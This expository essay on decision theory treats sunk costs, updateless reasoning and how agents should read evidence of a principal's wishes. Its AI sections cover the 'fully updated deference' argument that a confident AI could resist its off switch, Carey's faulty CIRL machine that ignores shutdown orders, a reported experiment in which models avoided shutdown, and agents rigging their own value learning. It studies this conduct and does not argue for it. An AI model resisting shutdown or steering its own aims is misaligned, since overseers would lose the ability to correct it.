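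Critics ask why an agent should act on its initial beliefs when it now has better ones. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theory is right about what is reasonable. It is less clear what counts as an agent's initial beliefs. Meacham prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have had before it had any evidence, because the first beliefs it actually had seem arbitrary. People may disagree about what an agent ought to believe without evidence, and the advice of Meacham's theory depends on the answer.

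Meacham admits that his own theory, cohesive decision theory, has odd results. Suppose a recovering alcoholic likes the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go, which is the naive Ulysses's mistake. A rule that picks the best policy is dangerous for an agent that may not follow that policy to the end. Meacham therefore concludes only that the standard theory's failures count against it, and allows that it may still be the best theory overall.

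### What the updateless rule leaves unsolved

The online post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that the updateless rule is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible by its initial beliefs. But it argues that in a complex world updateless agents would probably do worse on average, because bad initial beliefs could trap them and they would often fail to coordinate.

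Suppose two updateless agents must share 10. Each can insist on 7 or settle for 3, and if both insist, neither gets anything. Before they meet, each believes 80% of others will settle if they know it never backs down. Insisting is then worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, which is more than 3, so each adopts the policy of always insisting. When they meet, each sees that the other is insisting too. An agent that looked only ahead would now settle for 3, but these two keep insisting and get nothing, because they still judge their policies by their earlier belief that 80% of others would settle.

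Even an agent that starts with better beliefs may overlook something important, because nobody can list in advance everything that could happen. In Hammond's example, an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well may first compare the cost of drilling with the benefits of more water, and only later realise that a deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. An agency that kept to the policy it first judged best would go on drilling, because that policy was based on a model that left the neighbours out.

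For such cases Hammond recommends a mostly forward-looking procedure. Before each new choice, the agent drops the branches it can no longer reach and adds any newly recognised possibilities to those that remain. This is sensible for the agency, because predictions of what it will do don't affect the aquifer. The traveller needs a different procedure, because the driver acts on a prediction of what the traveller will do.

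So the updateless rule helps most when others can predict the agent fairly well, its initial beliefs are roughly right, and it can rely on itself to follow the policy. In many of these cases, an agent that could make binding commitments would do just as well, without having to give weight to possible worlds it knows it is not in.

### Bound on someone else's behalf

An agent acting for a principal has to ask which commitments the principal would have wanted to bind it to. Suppose the software contractor's server fails one night. A technician comes to repair it because she expects him to pay her $500 from the wholesaler's budget, though nothing obliges him to. Once the server is running, paying her brings the wholesaler nothing, assuming nobody needs her again. But if she had expected the contractor to withhold payment for that reason, she would have stayed at home.

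If the wholesaler would have approved such payments in advance, the contractor has the same case for paying as the traveller. The lack of an instruction may be evidence about this, since the wholesaler probably didn't want a rule for emergencies if he considered one and left it out. But if neither of them thought about emergencies, the contractor can infer almost nothing from the lack of an instruction. Asking the wholesaler in the morning may not settle it either, because a wholesaler who looks only ahead would refuse to pay for a repair he already has.

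The stakes are higher if someone blackmails the wholesaler through the contractor. By refusing to pay 10, the contractor risks a loss of 50 that the wholesaler alone would bear. The wholesaler might have chosen a policy of refusing, but he never did, and the contractor may have misjudged how often blackmailers threaten people who refuse. If there is time to ask the wholesaler, the contractor should let him decide.

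## What goes wrong for an agent that conditions on the past?

An agent that treats past spending as a reason to continue may be unable to abandon a project no longer worth finishing. If it knows this, it may turn down good projects for fear of getting stuck in them. An agent that uses the past only as evidence avoids both problems, but it can misread the evidence. It may count one observation several times, rely on consent that no longer applies, or become so sure of what its principal wants that it stops listening.

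### The price of quitting

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, model an agent for whom giving up feels like losing λ times whatever it has spent so far. If it has spent K, it goes on whenever

expected gain from continuing ≥ −λK.

With λ = ½ and 8 already spent, quitting feels like a loss of 4, so the agent will accept an expected loss of 3 to avoid it. If the agent had spent only 4, quitting would feel like a loss of 2, and it would stop.

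In *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) apply this rule to projects that depend partly on chance. In their example, a slot machine pays $10 a third of the time. A round normally costs $4, but the casino charges $3 for the first. The first round therefore gains 33 cents on average and the next loses 67 cents, so an unbiased gambler plays once and leaves.

Suppose a gambler has a λ of ⅓ and doesn't know it. She too plans to play once. But if she loses, quitting feels like losing $1, which is worse than the 67 cents another round would cost her on average, so she plays again. If the casino allows only two rounds, she loses 11 cents on average over the whole visit. If it lets her play as long as she likes, each loss makes quitting harder, so she keeps playing until she wins, losing $1 on average.

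A sophisticated gambler has the same bias but can predict what it will make her do. She knows that if she plays the first round and loses, she will play the second, and that this plan loses 11 cents on average. So she doesn't play at all, and misses the 33 cents that the unbiased gambler gains.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent, which is unaware of its bias, can lose far more than this. In a hopeless project where each further step costs λ times what the agent has already spent, taking one more step and then stopping seems to the agent no worse than stopping now. If it takes the step, it faces the same choice again with more money spent. Each step multiplies its total spending by 1 + λ, so the loss can grow exponentially with the length of the project. With λ = ½, ten steps multiply total spending by about 58.

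A sophisticated agent never starts a project on which it expects to lose, so it can lose only the value of the good projects it turns down or abandons too early. Let R be the reward for finishing and π the expected payoff of an unbiased agent. When the unbiased agent would give up after spending K, the sophisticated agent may go on, but only if it expects to lose no more than λK by doing so. The unbiased agent's failures can't cost it more than R − π on average, since its payoff is at most R minus those costs. The bias therefore costs the sophisticated agent at most λ(R − π). It also costs at most π, because the agent can always stay out and get 0. The smaller of these limits is greatest when the two are equal, so the loss is never more than

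λR ÷ (1 + λ).

With λ = ½, this is a third of the reward. In some projects, each step either completes the work or leads to one further step, as when a company keeps paying for another attempt at a product. For these, Kleinberg and colleagues prove a lower limit of λR/e when λ is at most 1, or about 18% of the reward for λ = ½. They suspect but haven't proved that no other kind of project is worse for such an agent.

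Sophistication also takes a lot of calculation. Whether the agent will be able to stop later depends on how much it will have spent by then, and the number of possible totals can double with every step. Finding its best plan is at least as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, a problem with no known fast general method.

The sunk cost bias can help someone who has another bias, as with Nozick's theatre-goer. In an example from the 2017 paper, a yoga class is worth 19 to a woman and takes effort worth 10. A basic gym membership costs 1, plus 2 for the class, while a deluxe membership costs 4 and includes it. She counts immediate effort and spending double, and her λ is ½. With the basic membership, she would skip the class, because the 12 in effort and fees would feel like 24, a net loss of 5, while wasting the membership would feel like a loss of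 only ½. With the deluxe membership, going feels like a net loss of 1 and staying at home like a loss of 2, so she goes. If she foresees this, she buys the deluxe membership and ends up 5 better off than with no membership. Without the sunk cost bias, she would foresee skipping the class with either membership and would buy neither.

### Charging the past to one option

Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, study someone who has T days to sell a car. She gets one offer a day and pays c in parking and upkeep for each day she waits. On any day, selling feels worse by λ times what she has spent so far.

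In their example, the seller has 12 days, c and λ are both 1, and every offer between 0 and 8 is equally likely. An unbiased seller begins by accepting any offer of about 4 or more, and makes 5.00 on average after costs. A biased seller who expects to be unbiased from tomorrow onward raises her minimum by about 1 each day. From the sixth day her minimum is above 8, the highest possible offer, so she can't sell until the last day, when she accepts any offer. She makes 3.12 on average. A sophisticated seller knows that waiting will make it harder for her to sell, and behaves as if each day cost 2 instead of 1. She accepts offers of about 2.3 or more and makes 4.76 on average.

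Another seller applies today's penalty to a sale on any day. The penalty lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so it cancels out, as the sunk cost s did in the standard argument for ignoring sunk costs. She makes 5.00, the same as the unbiased seller. Kawase and Nakayoshi call her naive, but the naive gambler in the slot-machine example resembles the seller who expects to be unbiased from tomorrow.

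They also prove the most each seller can lose compared with an unbiased one. The seller who expects to be unbiased tomorrow can lose up to λc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2, which is 55 with the numbers above. The sophisticated seller can lose up to λc(T − 1), or 11, and the seller whose penalty cancels out loses nothing.

Higher parking fees can even help the seller who expects to be unbiased tomorrow. If there is no deadline and parking costs 1 a day, she has a 21% chance of paying forever without selling. If parking costs 4 a day, she accepts the first offer, which is worth 4 on average. But these results assume a decision rule, and neither they nor the slot-machine theorems show how many people follow it.

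### One inbox, three silences

The software contractor has no such rule. He gives the $60,000 no weight and uses his client's behaviour only as evidence. If the client objects 90% of the time when he disapproves, one silent week has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises the probability of approval from 50% to about 90%. After three silent weeks, the contractor might cube this ratio and get odds of about 857 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

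That calculation treats each silence as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the client reads no reports at all. A client who doesn't read them stays silent every week, whatever he wants. The probability of three silences is then

if he approves: ½ × 0.95³ + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.929

if he disapproves: ½ × 0.10³ + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.501.

The likelihood ratio is now about 1.86, and the probability of approval is about 65%. The probability that the client reads nothing has risen from 50% to 70%, so the contractor has learned more about whether the client reads messages than about what the client wants.

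Further silence weakens the case for continuing. An approving client who reads the reports has a 37% chance of replying to at least one of nine, so nine silences make it more likely that this client isn't reading. The probability of approval falls to 0.62, and with the sums used earlier, the contractor should continue only if it is above 0.625. He should therefore continue after three silent reports but stop after nine. Multiplying the ratios would instead have made him almost certain of approval after nine.

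Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, find the same pattern in police line-ups. In their model, a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. At a biased line-up, such as one where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent and one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

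As the number of witnesses grows, the probability of guilt in this model falls back to 50%. *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a post on a statistics blog, questions this result and suggests that it may depend on an independence assumption. The result does depend on assuming that a biased line-up provides no information about guilt. In a similar example about testing the clay of a Roman pot, Gunn and colleagues note that if a faulty test still slightly favours the correct answer, enough results will raise the probability again. The same would be true of a client who never opens the reports but sometimes hears about the project from his staff.

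The contractor can also include a question that needs an answer in his reports to find out whether his client reads them. If he gets no reply, he should hesitate to treat the next silence as new evidence.

### Consent that no longer applies

Suppose the client backs the project at a meeting in March, leaving the contractor 90% sure that the client wants the software. Work then stops until July. If a client who wants the software has a 10% chance each month of no longer needing it, the probability that the client still wants it in July is 0.9 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.59. That is too low to justify continuing, even though the contractor has seen no sign that the client changed his mind.

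Some formal models leave out the possibility that a person's values change. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a model in which the human's values are set at random at the start and never change. An agent that relies on such a model should give a remark from last March as much weight as the same remark made yesterday. This does no harm if people's aims are fixed, but it is a poor way to predict what a business will want.

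Circumstances can also change while the client's aims stay the same. If he agreed to software for one warehouse and has since opened two more, his consent is evidence that he wants his stock under control, but only weak evidence that he wants this program. The contractor should ask what the client knew when he agreed, as courts do in ratification cases, and what he would say if he knew the current facts.

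### Learning too much

An agent that becomes too sure of its principal's aims may ignore a direct instruction. Suppose the client writes after three silent weeks to ask the contractor to stop. Perhaps 90% of disapproving clients would send this message, along with 1% of approving ones, who might have meant it for somebody else. The likelihood ratio for approval is 1/90. If the contractor starts from odds of 857 to 1 that the client approves, the message lowers them only to about 9.5 to 1. He still puts the chance of approval at about 90%, so by his own calculation he should carry on. If he starts from the more cautious probability of 0.65, the same message lowers it to 2%.

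A designer might try to prevent this by making an agent certain that people always say what they mean. Neth objects that the agent would then misunderstand people and do badly at tasks such as the board game Diplomacy, where players often deceive each other.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a difficulty that can arise even when an AI's arithmetic is correct. In its example, an AI believes that its true aim is one of three, all equally likely, and that people know which. It begins to pursue one of them, then sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that this aim is wrong and that the other two are now equally likely.

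Suppose the AI would achieve 10 by pursuing the right aim, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 4 by compromising between the two. If people switched it off and pursued the right aim themselves, they would achieve 6. The AI should let them switch it off, because guessing would achieve only 5 on average and compromising only 4.

But the AI might also be able to avoid being switched off, study people until it has worked out which aim is right, and then pursue that aim. If it identifies the right aim with probability q, this plan is worth 10q, which is more than 6 when q is above 60%. In the off-switch game, deferring benefits the AI because the human's decision is informative. An AI that has already learned everything people can teach it gains no information by deferring. An AI that can foresee reaching that point already has a reason to resist being switched off.

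Arbital discusses preventing this by making the AI believe that it can't learn its true aim by watching people. But the AI was willing to defer only because it believed that people's behaviour depended on which aim was right. If their behaviour depends on the aim, the AI can learn the aim by watching them, so an AI that believed it couldn't would have no reason to let them take over.

### Is the prior to blame?

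Full updating is harmless if the AI ends up with the right aim. Garber and colleagues showed that a party who knows everything the other knows can safely decide alone, and switching off such an AI would leave people worse off by their own standards. Defenders of uncertain agents therefore reply that the problem is the prior, the agent's starting beliefs. They argue that if an AI still has the wrong aim after considering all the evidence, its prior must have ruled out the right one or given it far too low a probability. Some add that an AI may be useful for a long time before it runs out of things to learn from people.

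Arbital agrees that a good enough prior would solve the problem, but says that as of 2017 nobody had proposed one that stood up to criticism. Another, practical objection is that people want an off switch in case the designers have made a mistake, and the prior may be one of those mistakes. If the AI lets people switch it off only when its prior is sound, the switch may fail when they most need it.

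Carey shows how this could happen in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a machine tries to serve a human but has to learn from her behaviour what she values. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 to her or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

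The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Warning it that θ is 1 makes the risky action look even better to it. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she expects to lose overall, however she gives her instructions. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the machine can decide whether to obey.

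She does much better if the designers build the machine so that it always shuts down when told to. She can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. This gives her 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can order a shutdown, it will take that route, and she expects to lose again.

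Carey also tries rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, the machine shuts itself down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what it would have got by carrying on, it will avoid the switch for even a tiny advantage.

A machine's good record of predicting people can also hide a fault. Under an earlier proposal, the machine does what the human suggests for a trial period, then acts for itself only if its model has predicted her suggestions well. Carey imagines a machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. The human keeps choosing the good action, and the machine predicts her perfectly because it treats the two as the same action. It passes the test and then performs the bad action forever. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately checked shutdown module that works even if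 much of the rest of the program is wrong.

### A request as new evidence

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that some well-known results make agents look more likely to refuse shutdown than they are. Under the assumptions of a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will stop anyone from pressing its off switch. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request gives the agent new evidence, because people who want to switch it off probably fear that something will go badly wrong. If the agent cares about people's wishes, the request also gives it a new reason to comply. Thorstad compares it to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to.

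On this view, anyone who predicts that an agent will cause a catastrophe by refusing to stop must assume that it is badly confused about what people want, or hardly cares, even when they tell it emphatically. Carey's faulty machine shows that such confusion is possible, and Thorstad challenges those who predict catastrophe to show that such cases are likely. But an agent can ignore an ordinary request without being so badly confused. The contractor who started from odds of 857 to 1 understood the client's message and conditioned on it, but it didn't change his decision.

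Thorstad also discusses a 2026 experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. The models may have resisted at first because they had been instructed to finish the problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about an AI that believes it has learned what people really want.

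### Faulty models and the rule itself

When the contractor treats an unread inbox as three separate silences, he conditions correctly but on a false model, and a better model would give him a better answer. Likewise, he can avoid relying on stale consent by asking what the client wants now instead of what the client wanted in March.

Good's theorem about free information gives a general reason to trust conditioning. Under its assumptions, deciding after a free observation is worth on average

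Σ P(E) × (value of the best option given E),

where E stands for each thing it might observe. This is never less than the value of the best option without looking. But P(E) is the agent's own probability, so the theorem guarantees only that the agent will expect to benefit from learning. It may be wrong about that.

Suppose the contractor plans to finish the software if the client stays silent about all nine reports, and to stop otherwise. If he treats the silences as separate pieces of evidence, he expects this plan to be worth about $4,700. If there is really an even chance that the client reads nothing, the plan loses about $137 on average. A contractor who ignored the silences would have kept his original estimate of 50%, stopped, and lost nothing.

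Conditioning can also fail when an agent does it correctly, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Carey's faulty machine assigns zero probability to a sign error in its own program, so nothing the human says can lead it to suspect one.

Neth cites a proof that even approximate conditioning is hard to compute in general, so a real agent has to simplify. Treating related observations as independent is a convenient simplification, and the agent can make it less dangerous by allowing for mistakes in its own model. If the contractor gives even a 5% probability to the client reading nothing, three silences raise the probability of approval to 94% instead of 99.9%. The client's message asking him to stop then lowers it to 16%, and he stops.

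## How does the answer change when the evidence can be manipulated?

Nobody was trying to mislead the contractor when he treated three silences from an unread inbox as separate evidence. But if an agent acts on evidence of what its principal wants, both the agent and other people may have a reason to tamper with that evidence. What an observation shows then depends on how it came about.

### The process behind an observation

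*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses the Monty Hall puzzle, in which there is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. You choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows you a goat. Whether you should switch to door 2 depends on how he chose which door to open. Suppose he always opens a door you didn't choose and always shows a goat. He then has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but opens it only half the time if the car is behind door 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 in favour of door 2, and you should switch. If he had picked one of the other doors at random and happened to show the same goat, the ratio would be 1 and switching wouldn't help.

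Naive conditioning rules out whatever an observation contradicts and leaves the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. It gives the right answer only if the observation was equally likely in every remaining case. Grünwald and Halpern find that this condition rarely holds. In another of their puzzles, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If the jailer names b whenever he truthfully can, but answers "c", then b will live and a is sure to die. By naive conditioning, prisoner a would instead put his chance of dying at one half.

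The solution is to condition on the jailer saying "c", which requires knowing how he decides what to say. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for cases where naive conditioning fails and the process that produces the evidence is hard to model.

The contractor has to ask the same question about silence. If he withheld the reports, the client's silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, just as if the client had never opened them. Even if he wanted to spare the client some worry and sincerely believes that the client approves, he is wrong to treat the silence as approval, because his sincerity doesn't change what the client knew. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) classes withholding information to avoid shutdown as manipulation, along with threats and deception.

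Selective reporting can be worse than none. Suppose the contractor's assistant can tell what the client thinks and sends him the reports only if the client approves. An approving client gets the reports and stays silent 95% of the time. A disapproving client never gets them, so he always stays silent. Silence is therefore 0.95 times as likely from an approving client as from a disapproving one, and it lowers the probability of approval from 50% to about 49%. A contractor who doesn't know what the assistant is doing would estimate it at about 90%.

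### Choosing whom to ask

An agent can also influence what it learns by choosing which evidence to gather. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how a machine that learns its values by asking questions could influence the answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until that person was tired, or ask a leading question. If it judges its success by whatever aim it ends up with, it has an incentive to steer the answers toward an aim that is easy to achieve.

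*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a child who can't decide between banking and medicine. She will ask one parent and adopt whichever aim that parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so she will score 10 if it becomes her aim, but only 1 if medicine does. Her beliefs about her parents determine how she can influence her own learning.

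If she knows that they agree on a career but doesn't know which one, asking either of them reveals the same fact. She can't change that fact, so her learning is uninfluenceable.

If their answers are independent, like two tosses of a coin, she has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent she asks. She can't make banking more likely, so her learning is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because if her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", her choice of parent decides her aim, though she doesn't know this when she asks.

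If a daughter choosing a career knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", her learning is riggable, because she can choose her aim by choosing which parent to ask. If she would rather be a banker, she asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues note that this is not really learning.

The contractor would be doing the same if he knew the client's warehouse manager loved the software and the finance director hated it, and he asked only the warehouse manager. He would already know the manager would say yes, so hearing it should not change his mind.

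### The definitions

Let h be a complete record of what an agent does and observes, R a possible aim, and w a way the world might be. A learning process assigns each aim a probability P(R | h) at the end of each record. It is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | w) links worlds to aims in such a way that, for every record and every aim,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's actions don't appear in the rule. They can help the agent find out which world it is in, but they can't change the right aim in that world.

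The child with independent parents fails this test. In one possible world, her mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor". If she asks her mother, she becomes certain that banking is the right aim in every world she might be in, including this one. But if she asks her father, the same reasoning makes medicine the right aim there, and a fixed rule can't give both answers for the same world.

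A process is unriggable if the aim that the agent can expect to end up with doesn't depend on its policy, π. In symbols,

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy, where e(h) is the average of the possible aims, weighted by their probabilities after record h. This must hold at the start and at every later point.

The expected aim is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Before the child with independent parents asks anyone, she gives banking a probability of 50%. Afterwards she will give it either 100% or 0%, with equal chances, so the average is still 50%. Ordinary beliefs updated by conditioning obey the same rule, which Armstrong calls conservation of expected evidence. Someone who updates this way can't expect new evidence to raise or lower a belief on average.

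Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that learns its aim from a coin toss. On heads it plays white and aims for white to win, and on tails it plays black and aims for black to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the aims assigned to heads and tails, but not the sides it plays. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will aim for white to win, so the process is unriggable. But if it swaps the aims, it will always aim for its own side to lose. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

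Armstrong's earlier paper gives a stricter test that rules this out. The agent's actions must not change its expected aim even given some further fact, such as how the coin will land. If the coin will land heads, the reversal changes the program's aim from a white win to a black one. The child with independent parents also fails, because her choice of parent matters if they disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected aims as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the matching uninfluenceable process can be very strange. For the child with independent parents, in the world where both parents say "banker", it can make the right aim 1.5 times banking minus 0.5 times medicine, which balances the averages but isn't what either parent meant.

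### A certain loss

A rigging agent may even choose an outcome that is worse by every aim it is considering. Suppose the child knows that her mother would tell her to go into banking and her father would tell her to go into medicine, and that asking her mother reduces her reward by 1. If banking is the right aim, she would get 9 by asking her mother and 10 by asking her father. If medicine is the right aim, she would get 0 by asking her mother and 1 by asking her father. Asking her father is better in both cases. But she asks her mother, because she compares the 9 she would get if her mother made banking her aim with the 1 she would get if her father made medicine her aim.

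Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice when it follows its best policy. If the process is riggable, there is always some way to replace the agent's possible aims with others, without changing the structure of the learning process, that would lead the agent to make such a sacrifice.

### What the answer would have been

The remedy is to make the aim depend on something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If you tell a machine to pursue whatever aim is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. It can't choose its own aim this way if you tell it to pursue the one someone wrote there an hour ago, or the one someone would have put there if you had never switched the machine on. In the last case it could still write in the envelope, but it would learn nothing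 about its aim by doing so.

This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy π₀, and the right aim in each world is then whatever the agent would have learned there by following the default:

P(R | w) = Σ P(h | π₀, w) × P(R | h).

If the default is to ask the mother, the child's aim is whatever her mother would say, even if she never asks.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world. The agent starts next to its father, with its mother two squares away on the other side. Taking money adds 10 to the score if the agent's aim is banking, and taking a stethoscope adds 1 if its aim is medicine. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the score. An ordinary agent adopts the aim recommended by the first parent it visits, and gives each aim equal weight if it visits neither. A counterfactual agent uses "go to the mother" as its default. The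 table gives the best policy's score in each case, treating the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Visits neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
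| Their answers are independent | Asks its father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks its father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because banking becomes its aim only once it hears that answer. In the second, it avoids both parents because it knows what they will say. As long as it doesn't ask, it can count the money at half its value, or 5, which is more than the stethoscope is worth.

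The counterfactual agent never does worse here, partly because the test counts its default as correct. If the default had been to ask the father, the test would have counted medicine as the right aim in the first case. Someone still has to choose whose answer counts, even though the method stops the agent from choosing its own aim.

It also takes a lot of work in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say a process that people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them.

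### When stopping gives something away

An agent may also continue a project to influence what other people believe about it. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, explain how this motive could lead a rational manager to stick with a bad project.

In their model, a manager picks one of two projects, only one of which suits the circumstances. Talented managers are more likely to know at the start which one. A manager who doesn't know has to guess, and finds out after work has begun. He can then switch, at a cost. Future employers see which projects he ran and how they turned out, but not what he knew or when. If he switches, they can tell that he found out late, which suggests he is less talented, so they pay him less.

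Suppose that half of managers are talented, and that 80% of talented managers and 40% of the others see the right project at once. The rest guess, and half of them guess wrong, so 10% of talented managers and 30% of the others start the wrong project. Assume for simplicity that employers see only whether a manager switched. If everyone who started the wrong project switched, a manager who switched would have a 25% chance of being talented. The 90% of talented managers and 70% of the others who started the right project wouldn't switch, so a manager who didn't switch would have about a 56% chance of being talented.

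Suppose employers would pay 80 more for a manager who was certainly talented than for one who certainly wasn't, and that pay rises in proportion to the probability that a manager is talented. Switching would then cost a manager (0.5625 − 0.25) × 80 = 25 in future pay. If nobody switched, employers would learn nothing about a manager's talent from seeing them stick with a project, and the first manager to switch would lose (0.5 − 0.25) × 80 = 20.

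So he always switches if switching would improve the project by more than 25 after its costs, and never does if the improvement would be less than 20. In between, he switches only some of the time, for example five times in nine when the improvement is 22.5. Kanodia and colleagues prove that the general model has the same three ranges.

We may therefore learn nothing about the project from the manager's persistence. In the example, 80% of managers start the right one. If switching would bring an improvement of 30, only managers with the right project continue. If it would bring only 10, everyone continues, and the chance that a project is the right one stays at 80%. Someone who then took persistence as a sign of confidence would repeat the contractor's mistake about silence.

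In the model, the manager owns the first project, so he bears the loss from sticking with it. A hired manager would have even less reason to switch, since most of the gain from switching would go to his employer. The software contractor may have a similar motive to continue if abandoning the program would show other clients that he had misjudged the job. The wholesaler should then be wary of treating the contractor's wish to continue as evidence that the software will work.

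Kanodia and colleagues suggest that the model could also explain the Concorde effect. If a problem can come to light at any stage, discovering it later reflects worse on the manager. He would then switch early in a project, when little money has gone into it, and carry on later, when a lot has, even though the sunk cost would play no part in his decision.

The effect disappears if employers can see what the manager knew, if talent makes little difference to them, or if they are already almost sure how talented he is. It would also disappear if employers could bind themselves to ignore switching. But an employer who learns something useful about a manager will want to use it, and Kanodia and colleagues doubt that firms could promise to ignore it forever. Their model shows that escalation can be rational for the manager, but not how often managers escalate for this reason.

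### Staged spending and staged silence

A principal may also want to mislead whoever is studying his choices. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) considers a regulator who offers people incentives to make sustainable choices and uses their past choices to estimate how responsible they are. A very responsible person may gain by imitating a less responsible one. Similarly, the wholesaler could hide how much he wants the software in the hope of a discount. He has less reason to mislead the contractor about whether to finish it, because the contractor is trying to do what he wants.

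Other people may have more to gain from manipulating the evidence. Suppose the wholesaler's IT manager will get a $2,000 bonus if the project survives the year. The reports go through him, so he can keep the wholesaler silent without spending anything, by not passing them on. To the contractor, this would look the same as if the wholesaler had read every report and approved. The IT manager could also try to fake enthusiasm by buying $5,000 worth of scanners that work only with the new software, but if he had to use his own money, they would cost him more than the bonus. If the contractor knows this, the scanners are better evidence than silence that the wholesaler wants the software.

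Costly acts are therefore usually harder to fake than omissions. Anyone who can block a message can produce silence, and silence looks the same whatever its cause. But a costly act is harder to fake only if the person who might be faking it bears the cost. If the IT manager can charge the scanners to the wholesaler's account, buying them shows only what the IT manager wants. An omission can also be costly. If the wholesaler knows he can cancel by Friday for a $10,000 refund and lets the deadline pass, he has given up $10,000, like the player in the earlier game who turned down a sure payoff.

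The amount someone has spent is a poor measure of how reliable the evidence is. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves that honest signals can cost the sender nothing and can even benefit it, contrary to a long-standing theory in biology that animals' signals can be honest only if they are costly to send. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating. A wholesaler who wants the software will use the scanners, so buying them may cost him nothing overall. The purchase is good evidence because a wholesaler who didn't want the software would waste $5,000 on them.

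The kind of cost matters too. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show other states that they are serious. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public threat that would lose them support at home if they backed down. The money the wholesaler has already spent shows what he wanted when he spent it. If he promises his own customers a new system by June, he will also have a reason in May to want it finished.

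### Ignoring the evidence or discounting it

The contractor could avoid being fooled by ignoring silence altogether. He would then stay at a 50% probability of approval and stop the project. But suppose the reports do reach the client. Using the figures for the more outspoken client, going on after silence and stopping after an objection is worth

0.5 × 0.95 × $15,000 − 0.5 × 0.10 × $25,000 = $5,875

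on average. A contractor who ignores silence gives this up.

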